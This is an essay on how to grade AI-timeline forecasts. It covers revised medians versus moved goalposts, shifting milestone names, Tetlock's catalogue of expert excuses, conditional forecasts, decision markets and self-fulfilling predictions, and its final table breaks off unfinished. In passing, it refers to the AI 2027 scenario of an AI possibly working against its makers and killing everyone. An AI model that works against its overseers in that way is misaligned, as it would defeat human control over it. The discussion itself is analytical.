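The same update does contain a forecast that a grader can use. Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, the evidence will favor them over a skeptic who gave 5% by between 7 to 1 and 13 to 1, depending on which colleague is graded. If 2027 ends without it, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, the evidence will favor the skeptic by between 1.5 to 1 and 2.7 to 1.

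## When is a changed forecast an update, and when is it a moved goalpost?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's fourth set of forecasts that year. Changing a forecast is no sign of bad faith, since someone who never does it is probably ignoring evidence. But a forecaster who can change the terms after the event can never be graded wrong, so graders have to check whether a revision changed the forecast or the terms for judging it.

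Forecasters update honestly when they state the old forecast, the new one and the evidence that came in between, and still let the old forecast be scored. They move the goalposts when they change the event, the date or the standard afterwards and still claim credit for the original prediction.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A year later she lowers this to 30% because progress has slowed. If AGI does not arrive, her first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and her second gets 0.09. Forecasting tournaments usually average the score over all the days a question is open, which here gives about 0.225. She gets credit for changing her mind, but only from the day she did so. If she had instead kept her forecast at 60% until January 2028 and then said that by "AGI" she had meant an AI that writes most of a company's code, she would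 be claiming 0.16 for a forecast that scored 0.36.

### Why medians drift later

Forecasters have to push their medians back as time passes, even if nothing surprising happens. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Suppose the forecaster also gives 5% to each of the next few years. The median is then the middle of 2029. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI, 70 points of probability remain, and the new median is the date that splits them in half, which is the end of 2031. The median has moved back two and a half years, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet.

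Repeated large revisions in the same direction to the probability of one fixed event suggest that the forecaster keeps reacting too slowly to the evidence. A forecaster who expects to say 30% next year should say 30% now. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Small declines are normal, however, when a deadline approaches and nothing happens.

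### Eight years of dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave up to January 2026, with a quotation or explanation for most of them. The last rows below come from the team's three later updates. The project now uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

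| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record | Human-level AI, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record | Human-level AI, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record | "Point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Kokotajlo: unspecified. Lifland: transformative AI |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Unspecified |
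| November 2023 | 2027 | No record | Kokotajlo: AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | AGI |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | AGI |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion. Lifland: AGI |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | TED-AI |
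| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | TED-AI |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | TED-AI, if nobody slows AI down |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028, across the team | 35% to 65% before 2028, across the team | TED-AI, if nobody slows AI down |

Both men have moved their forecasts both earlier and later, as one would hope. A hostile reader could still make Kokotajlo look bad by picking two rows, because his median was about three years away in April 2025 and still about three years away in April 2026.

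The early rows deserve less trust than the later ones. The project derived each of the dates for 2018 and early 2020 from a single probability. Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier during 2020, but the milestone also changed, from human-level AI to a point of no return, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was a change of mind. Lifland admits that he has forgotten exactly why he moved his date to 2038 and then to 2035. For these revisions, a grader has the old and new dates but little of the evidence behind the change.

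The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues is much better. It gives Kokotajlo's old median for an "automated coder" (late 2029) and his new one (mid-2028), and lists the reasons for the change. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Another reason Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier is that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would have to be to reach the automated coder milestone. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one-year tasks. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings in task length, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. This was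 an update rather than a moved goalpost, because the milestone itself stayed the same and he announced the change.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity by AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which also ran in the *Guardian*, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted 2027, the year fully autonomous coding arrives in the *AI 2027* scenario, with a new estimate in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. *Inc.* went further, claiming in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, although in the one ending of *AI 2027* where AI kills everyone, it does so by mid-2030.

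The apparent seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034, came from comparing two different kinds of estimate. The authors had given 2027 as the single most likely year. The new dates came from a mathematical model run with every input set to its median, which can give quite a different answer from the median of many runs. The project's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, although the stories presented the results as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

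The authors had a good case. They had stressed their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo had said publicly, two months before it came out, that his median was 2028. Even the *Guardian*'s story described 2027 as only a "most likely" guess.

Critics reply that a title naming a year encourages this misreading, because far more people see the title than read the caveats. Kokotajlo now partly agrees. Of the three titles he liked best at the time, he now thinks only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been an improvement. The AI Futures Project also conceded that the right comparison was "tricky" to make, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

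The newspapers exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast, but there had been one. In November 2025 he had described his timelines as "a bit longer", which understates a delay of about two years to something he had expected in only about three years.

The project then strengthened its critics' case by announcing, in the title of its November 2026 update, that the intelligence explosion looked set for 2027 "After All". Those two words suggest that the original forecast was right, but in January the forecasters had complained about journalists who treated 2027 as a confident prediction. If they gave a 2027 intelligence explosion only a 20% chance, as Scott Alexander's "80th percentile" description implies, they would get a poor Brier score of 0.64 if it happened. In the text of the update they were more careful, and called the acceleration "very unexpected".

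### Four milestones with similar names

The forecasts in *AI 2027* were largely about a superhuman coder. By the start of 2026 the project was forecasting an automated coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead kept AC as the main milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the team led with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which has to replace human researchers as well as programmers. TED-AI, which covers nearly all cognitive work, is harder still.

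Superhuman coder and Automated Coder (AC) are both reasonable milestones, but switching between them can hide how much a forecast has moved. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for AC was early 2032 in January 2026. Those dates are up to two years apart, but Lifland considers AC slightly easier, so his view had moved by more than that.

The choice of milestone also affects how far apart two forecasters seem. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland were a little over two years apart on AC but four years apart on TED-AI, because Lifland expected a much longer gap between the two milestones. When Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update was discussed on LessWrong, one commenter placed his views between the two men's, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

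Other forecasters are timing different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible endpoints, including the development of an AI with a particular ability, the moment when humans can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. People use the word "timelines" for all of them. An honest forecaster could give a different year for each, which a careless reader could mistake for changes of mind.

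The August update also made the project's dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The project's documents had previously implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters had not thought much about this and that some had assumed the dates did not. The project was honest in announcing the change, but it also edited its supporting documents to match, so a grader will need archived copies to find out what the earlier forecasts meant.

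A change of opinion is easier to measure if the question stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports new answers, gathered in June, to a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that the institute's panel first answered in the summer of 2025. If the wording and the panel stay fixed, any difference in the answers is a change of mind.

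### Sceptics under the same test

Lifland himself made the clearest concession by a sceptic, because he named his error and the evidence, and gave a new number. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he generally assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward short timelines. He had also joined others in forecasting how well AI would soon do on two standard tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). In July 2022 he wrote that "I (and the crowd) badly underestimated progress" on both, and moved his median to 2050.

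According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. He did not redefine "agent" or say that he had been misunderstood. However, his first remark was about the agents available at the time, so he changed a judgment about existing tools rather than a dated forecast.

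Some forecasters conceded that they had predicted too little progress, even though their critics had thought they predicted too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited a March 2025 article in which he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He had estimated what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and by October 2026 he could see that his estimates were too low. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

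Other sceptics have held their position. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* gives a date, so it can be graded, though not for several years. In May 2026 Yarrow Bouchard replied to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, which argued that sceptics could no longer dismiss short timelines as speculation. Bouchard answered that an investment bubble, or useful products that never lead to AGI, would explain AI companies' growing revenue just as well. Bouchard also criticized METR's graph of task lengths. This reply was neither a concession nor a moved goalpost. Disputing the evidence is fair, though it would be more persuasive if Bouchard also said what evidence would be enough.

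Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to changing a standard when they qualified their prediction about geopolitical forecasting by saying that advances in AI could improve human forecasters too. But nobody had yet shown the prediction to be false, so they were not rescuing a failed claim.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests a more useful way to concede part of a claim. He argues that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can therefore concede the direction, as Williams does in his title, and still dispute the speed. The distinction is more suspect when forecasters apply it to their own predictions. Someone who predicted AGI by 2027 and later claims to have been "directionally correct" has dropped the date, which was the part of the forecast that could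 be proved wrong.

### Tetlock's catalogue of excuses

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events in a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The experts typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years of experience, yet they barely did better than someone who gives every outcome a one in three chance. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, beat "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

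Tetlock also measured how much the experts changed their minds when events surprised them, compared with how much Bayes' rule says they should have. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while a rival theory gives it 30%. The event does not happen. The expert's confidence in the theory should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36,

a drop of about 44 points. Tetlock found that foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In this example the fox would end up at about 54% and the hedgehog at about 72%. Some hedgehogs even moved the wrong way and became more confident. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about AI forecasters, saying that many of November's dramatic revisions were changes people should have made months earlier.

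Many of Tetlock's experts explained away their failed forecasts. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three of their defences as "off on timing, close call, bad luck", and Collins describes others. All of these defences have appeared, or easily could, in arguments about AI.

Kokotajlo used the "off on timing" excuse in August 2026, when he wrote that events were roughly following *AI 2027*, "just going a bit slower". The excuse was respectable because he gave a number that could also prove wrong. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The case of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is harder to judge. According to *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, he predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by September of that year at the latest. Narayanan thought many companies had more or less reached that level by September 2026.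 A defender can say that Amodei was only a year out, but he had allowed at most six months for something that took up to 18.

The "close call" defence is that the prediction almost came true, or came true in a way the test missed. The AI Futures Project was tempted to use it for its biggest error, a prediction about how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a particular survey. The survey showed no change, but the forecasters thought AI was obviously getting more attention than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may well be right about the survey, but to their credit, they still called the prediction an error.

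Tetlock noticed that experts who defended their own failed forecasts as near misses almost never made the same allowance for other people whose predictions had not come true. That suggests a test for partisans of either camp. For example, anyone who gives Aschenbrenner credit for coming within a factor of two on AI revenue should give equal credit to a sceptic whose number is too low by the same factor.

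Bad luck is sometimes a good explanation for a surprising result, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. The August model by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of the reported acceleration at less than 4%. In November they could have blamed bad luck, but they looked for mistakes in the model instead.

Experts also told Tetlock that they had "made the right mistake", because it is safer to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Defenders of *AI 2027* have similarly argued that it was worth publishing even if its dates prove too early, because it alerted readers to real dangers. That might justify publishing a warning, but it doesn't make the dates more accurate. Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for this defence, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

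Finally, some hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. The normal-technology camp has a claim to this defence, because it has always talked about decades. But a forecaster in the AGI-race camp can also use it, by saying that superintelligence is coming whatever happens in 2027. Tetlock's experts held such opposed views that only a few of them could have been right about the long run. The two camps can't both be right about it either, so an appeal to the long run can't support one over the other now.

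Faulty memory makes all these excuses easier to believe. Many of the experts later recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so an update should quote the old forecast.

### A checklist for changed forecasts

- Does the forecaster quote the old forecast, with its date and probability, and can anyone still find the original?
- Do the old and new numbers describe the same milestone, under the same conditions, for the same person?
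- Are both numbers medians, or both modal years?
- Is there more to explain than the drift that comes from time passing, and what evidence explains it?
- Does the forecaster accept the old forecast's score, or claim credit for a different prediction?
- Would the forecaster accept the same excuse from the other camp?

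## How should an "if this, then that" forecast be scored?

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. If governments imposed a pause in spring 2027 and the year ended without SAR, the forecasters could reasonably say that their forecast had not been tested. A sceptic could just as reasonably reply that this condition meant the forecast was never likely to be proved wrong. Who has the better case depends on what the forecasters meant by the condition.

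### What the texts assume

The November forecast of SAR in 2027 is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The next sentence, which gives the odds of AI that can automate all white-collar work, doesn't repeat the condition.

Presumably the condition still applies, because in August the AI Futures Project had said that all its forecasts from then on would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". That wording is much stricter. A company that delays a model six weeks for safety tests is not going as fast as is technically feasible, but few people would call the delay a substantial slowdown. Every company does some things more slowly than it could, so the August condition, taken literally, is never met and the forecasts can't be wrong. The project probably meant something milder, because its own example is the absence of government intervention.

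The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on what a committee of executives and officials decides in October 2027 to do about an AI that may be working against its makers. In the slowdown ending, the committee "votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess". The AI Futures Project dated its milestones for the race ending only: a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a vastly superhuman AI researcher in November and superintelligence in December. Only the last two dates could therefore be missed because of a vote to slow down. If March passes without a superhuman coder, the scenario has missed that date regardless of the October vote. Neither ending covers a slowdown that starts before October 2027, such as the pause that Lifland and colleagues now want.

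Aschenbrenner's conditions are about security. In *Situational Awareness* he writes, "If we can't keep model weights secure, we're just building AGI for the CCP" (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). He is less consistent about the theft of research secrets. In one passage he warns that unless security improves within a year or two, "we may well irreversibly supply China" with the key breakthroughs. Elsewhere in the chapter he predicts the leak without the condition or the "may well". If the labs had tightened their security in 2025 and nothing had leaked by June 2026, a grader would have to mark the unconditional prediction wrong and the conditional one untested.

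The same chapter has a better example of a conditional forecast, which Aschenbrenner attributes to an unnamed security expert. The expert thought China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority, even after a crash effort by the companies, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance to single digits. This forecast gives an expected outcome for each of two policies.

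### Three meanings of "if"

In elementary logic, the claim "if nobody slows AI down, SAR will arrive in 2027" is false only if nobody slows AI down and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027. If anybody does slow AI down, the claim is automatically true.

A forecaster more often means a conditional probability, which works like a bet on a tennis match that the bookmaker refunds if rain stops play. If somebody slows AI down, the forecast is void and the forecaster gets neither credit nor blame.

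The claim can also be causal, meaning that leaving AI alone would bring about SAR in 2027. This usually implies that a slowdown would prevent it. Testing the claim requires comparing two versions of 2027, but people will see only one.

| What happens | Logical claim | Conditional probability | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, SAR arrives | True | Hit | Plausible, but SAR might have arrived despite a slowdown |
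| No slowdown, no SAR | False | Miss | Wrong |
| Slowdown, SAR arrives | True | Void | Wrong about what a slowdown would prevent |
| Slowdown, no SAR | True | Void | Unsettled, since SAR might not have arrived anyway |

The logical reading gives absurd results with probabilities. Someone might think a slowdown is 90% likely and that SAR has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 without one. The logical claim fails only if there is no slowdown and no SAR, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. So this person should be 91% confident that "if nobody slows AI down, SAR will arrive in 2027", even though they think SAR is very unlikely without a slowdown. Readers would not guess this low estimate from the sentence. Yet a forecaster who counts a void forecast as a success is relying on the logical reading.

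The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is also easy to misread as a prediction of what would happen if the committee slowed down. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that part of the aim was to ask, "if we condition on success, what does that look like?" The team had tried to write a happy ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one with realistic geopolitics. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the published version.

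The chance of success given a slowdown can be very different from the chance of a slowdown given success. Suppose 100 possible futures reach the committee's vote, and 40 lead to a slowdown and 60 to a race. If 8 of the slowdowns and 2 of the races end well, then 80% of the futures that end well include a slowdown, but only 20% of the slowdowns end well. The slowdown ending was never a forecast that slowing down would work, so a slowdown followed by disaster would not refute it. The authors do make a causal claim in a note beside the story, where they say that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

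### Three numbers instead of one

A forecaster can make a conditional claim much easier to grade by giving three probabilities. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of an AI takeoff in 2027 if there is no slowdown, a 10% chance if there is one, and a 50% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability of a takeoff is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The table shows the Brier score for each number under every outcome.

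| What happens | Her probability of this | Slowdown (50%) | Takeoff if no slowdown (80%) | Takeoff if slowdown (10%) | Takeoff overall (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, takeoff | 40% | 0.25 | 0.04 | Void | 0.30 |
| No slowdown, no takeoff | 10% | 0.25 | 0.64 | Void | 0.20 |
| Slowdown, takeoff | 5% | 0.25 | Void | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Slowdown, no takeoff | 45% | 0.25 | Void | 0.01 | 0.20 |

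A grader has to leave the void entries blank. Writing 0 there would award a perfect score for a forecast that nobody tested.

If she had published only the 80%, by her own estimate there would have been a 50% chance that it could not be scored. With all three numbers, every outcome gives her a score for the slowdown forecast and a score for one of the takeoff forecasts. If she had given a slowdown a 5% chance and then blamed one for the lack of a takeoff, her slowdown forecast would score 0.90, close to the worst possible. She could protect herself by putting the chance of a slowdown at 90%, but then her overall probability of a takeoff would be only 17%, and readers would see that her 80% applied only if there was no slowdown, which she gave a 10% chance.

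With the logarithmic score, the penalties for the two parts of the forecast add up to the penalty for the combination. In the top row of the table, she gave 0.5 to no slowdown and 0.8 to a takeoff if there was no slowdown. The penalties, using natural logarithms, are 0.69 and 0.22, which add up to 0.92 when summed before rounding. She would have received the same penalty for giving 0.4 to the combination directly, so splitting the forecast in two neither helps nor hurts her.

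The three numbers can also be used to work out how much to learn from the result. Suppose a sceptic agrees about the chance of a slowdown, but puts the chance of a takeoff at 10% without one and 5% with one, or 7.5% overall. The year ends with no takeoff. Someone who compares only the overall forecasts will conclude that the evidence favors the sceptic by 1.7 to 1 (0.925 against 0.55), whether or not a slowdown happened. The right figure is 4.5 to 1 (0.9 against 0.2) if there was no slowdown, and less than 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence, if there was one.

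### What counts as a substantial slowdown?

This arithmetic works only if people can agree whether there was a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has used the word for very different things. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company switches to a safer model that speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the dangerous one. In July 2026 the group proposed an international agreement that would stretch the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", as Thomas Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

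Between those extremes, a small slowdown could decide the grade. Aschenbrenner discusses security measures that would slow a lab's research by 10%. If every lab had adopted such measures on the day of the November forecast, anything due in December 2027 would have slipped into January or February 2028. The forecasters could blame the missed date on a deliberate slowdown, and a sceptic could object that 10% is not substantial.

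"Deliberate" is vague too. It excludes the slower growth in computing power and staff that the AI Futures Project was already expecting in February, so that can't void the forecast. But if a government restricted new data centers to keep electricity cheap, its deliberate act would slow AI even though that was not its purpose, and it is unclear whether that would count.

Mowshowitz uses a simpler condition. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if "we do nothing to slow down" and there is still nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. Checking whether anyone did anything is easier than checking whether they did enough. But even a trivial measure would void the forecast, and somebody will almost certainly take one in the two years left.

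Forecasters can avoid some of these disputes by predicting what AI will be able to do, whether or not people allow it to. When Redwood Research turned Anthropic's prediction into tests, it asked whether AI could automate most remote office work if regulation did not prevent this and companies used their computing power for it. A law that kept AI out of law firms would not affect the result, although a pause in training new models still would.

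### The forecasts that never get a grade

Vague conditions do the most damage when someone interprets them after the outcome is known. If SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast's defenders will have a good reason to look for a slowdown that might void it, but nobody will look for one if SAR does arrive.

Suppose a forecaster makes 200 predictions of the form "if A, then an 80% chance of B", and B happens in only 100 cases. That is a poor record, but if she can find a reason to void 75 of her 100 misses, B happened in 100 of the remaining 125 cases, which is exactly 80%. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know whether B happened should decide whether A did.

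Even a careful grader can get a biased sample, because conditions don't fail at random. People are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing alarmingly fast, and an alarming forecast can help cause that slowdown. A forecast of rapid progress that assumes no slowdown is therefore more likely to become void in the futures where it was right.

Of 200 hypothetical futures, 100 have AI on course for a takeoff in 2027. Governments slow AI down in 75 of those 100 futures, and in 25 of the 100 where AI is not on course for a takeoff. The slowdown prevents the takeoff in a third of the 75.

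| | Futures | On course for takeoff | Takeoffs | Share with a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments slow AI down | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50% |
| Governments leave AI alone | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| If they slowed it down in every future | 200 | 100 | 67 | 33% |
| If they left it alone in every future | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Suppose a forecaster says that AI would have a 50% chance of a takeoff if governments left it alone, and she is right about cause and effect. A grader can score her only in the futures where governments did leave it alone. If a takeoff happens in 25% of those futures, she will look badly overconfident even though her forecast was correct.

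The example also shows why a conditional probability can't be read as the effect of a policy. The correct conditional forecasts of a takeoff are 25% without a slowdown and 50% with one. A minister who took these as effects would conclude that slowing AI down doubles the chance of a takeoff, but it actually cuts the chance from 50% to 33%. Similarly, hospital patients are more likely to die than people at home, mostly because they were already ill when they arrived.

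A branching story partly avoids this problem. The two endings of *AI 2027* share a history up to October 2027, so they do not compare an alarmed world with a calm one. But *AI 2027* gives the slowdown ending extra luck, so the differences between the endings don't measure the effect of the vote.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Hanson's "decision market" has a separate market for each option. The decision maker uses the prices to pick the option with the best predicted outcome, then cancels all trades in the other markets.

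This can reward lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert's payment depends on how much they improve the market's forecasts, so they can profit only from what they know about A. If they report honestly, the manager hires B, the market for A closes without paying, and they earn nothing. If they raise A's figure to 70% and push B's below that, the manager hires A, the expert gets paid, and the lie about B goes undetected because B never does the project.

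Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can prevent this in a market where the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that reviews this work, even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by steering it toward a worse option.

Chen and colleagues found a remedy in chance. The manager usually hires the favorite but sometimes, at random, hires the other developer. The expert's score for the chosen developer is then divided by the probability of that choice. If s is the score for a forecast and d the probability that the manager picks that option, the expected payment is

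d × (s / d) = s,

so the expert can no longer gain by changing d. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 90% of the time. With the Brier score, correcting A from 60% to 70% improves the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01, whoever the favorite is. Pushing B down from 80% to 65% now worsens it by 0.15², or 0.0225. The lie costs more than the correction earns.

They also proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If the manager will never hire B, two experts who disagree only about B will expect identical payments from any given report, so no rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know exactly how the manager will decide, as long as they trust that every option is possible.

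Randomizing also removes the bias in the example with 200 futures. If the decision to slow AI down were made by lottery, alarming and calm futures would be equally likely to get a slowdown, and the conditional probabilities would match the true effects of 33% and 50%.

Randomizing the decision has obvious drawbacks. The decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and making this rarer increases the possible payments. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, scores for forecasts about it are multiplied by 100. A manager may accept this for a hiring decision, but no government will decide by lottery whether to halt the development of superintelligence, and it would have only one draw.

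*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. For example, experts might forecast what an independent panel will conclude in 2029 about the effect an AI slowdown had or would have had. The panel would report even if there was no slowdown, so no forecast would be void, but the scores would be only as good as the panel's judgment.

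### The case for conditional advice

Conditional forecasts are hard to score, but policymakers need them. A minister deciding whether to slow AI down wants to know what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. An overall forecast of 45% is little use to her, because it includes a guess about her own decision. Two advisers who agreed completely about the technology could give her overall forecasts of 45% and 17%, only because one thought a slowdown was 50% likely and the other thought it was 90% likely.

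The AI Futures Project defended its August condition on these grounds, saying that forecasts for development at full speed are "more informative" than forecasts that try to allow for various levels of slowdown. This is a good argument for publishing the conditional forecast, but the minister also needs to know what a slowdown would achieve. The project may be able to tell her, because in August it added a simulation of the leading company's training runs to its model, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

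People who forecast technology may have no special insight into politics, and could fairly leave the probability of a slowdown to someone else. But a grader needs somebody to estimate it, because the headline forecast of November covers only the case without a slowdown. If there is a substantial slowdown in 2027, that forecast will get no score.

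## How does scoring work when a forecast can change the outcome?

A forecast of an AI takeoff might alarm governments enough that they slow AI down, which would help make the forecast wrong. Publishing a forecast can also make an event more likely. If officials in Washington read that a race with China is inevitable, they may start one. The proof that honesty earns the best Brier score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

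### The bank and the comet

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton tells a story about a sound bank that fails because of a rumor. In 1932, depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, and it fails within two days. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet.

Merton thought wars could start the same way as bank runs. If two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", each answers the other's defensive moves with its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war about. Afterwards, he warned, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start. In a footnote, he called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", in which people's reaction to a forecast stops it from coming true.

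In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in separate work on how polls affect elections, proved that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that is still right after people react to it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. The proofs answered some economists who had concluded that such reactions made public forecasting hopeless, a view that Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis.

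A graph can show the proof for a single probability, with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. A forecast is correct if it lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the resulting probability can't be below 0%, and it ends on or below the diagonal because the resulting probability can't be above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

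If the curve does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance zero, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%, so every forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that correct public forecasts may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

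Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 method requires knowing how much people will believe the forecast. Aschenbrenner could hardly have known in June 2024 how much people would believe *Situational Awareness*.

When a forecast can change the outcome, several different forecasts can each be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that can truthfully publish a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, because readers' reactions will make any of those numbers right. This can happen when people copy what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", and calls those who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic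 jam, "hermits". If the American and Chinese governments are trackers, "they will race" and "they will not race" could each be accurate if the governments read and believe it.

### Two examples with the Brier score

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a probability p of a race, the race happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0% leaves a 20% chance of a race, and a forecast of 100% raises it to 80%. The only correct forecast is 50%, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p.

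Suppose instead that the forecast works as a warning, so that the probability of a race is 0.8 − 0.6p. The correct forecast is again 50%. The table gives the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a race if the forecast encourages it | Expected score | Chance of a race if the forecast is a warning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
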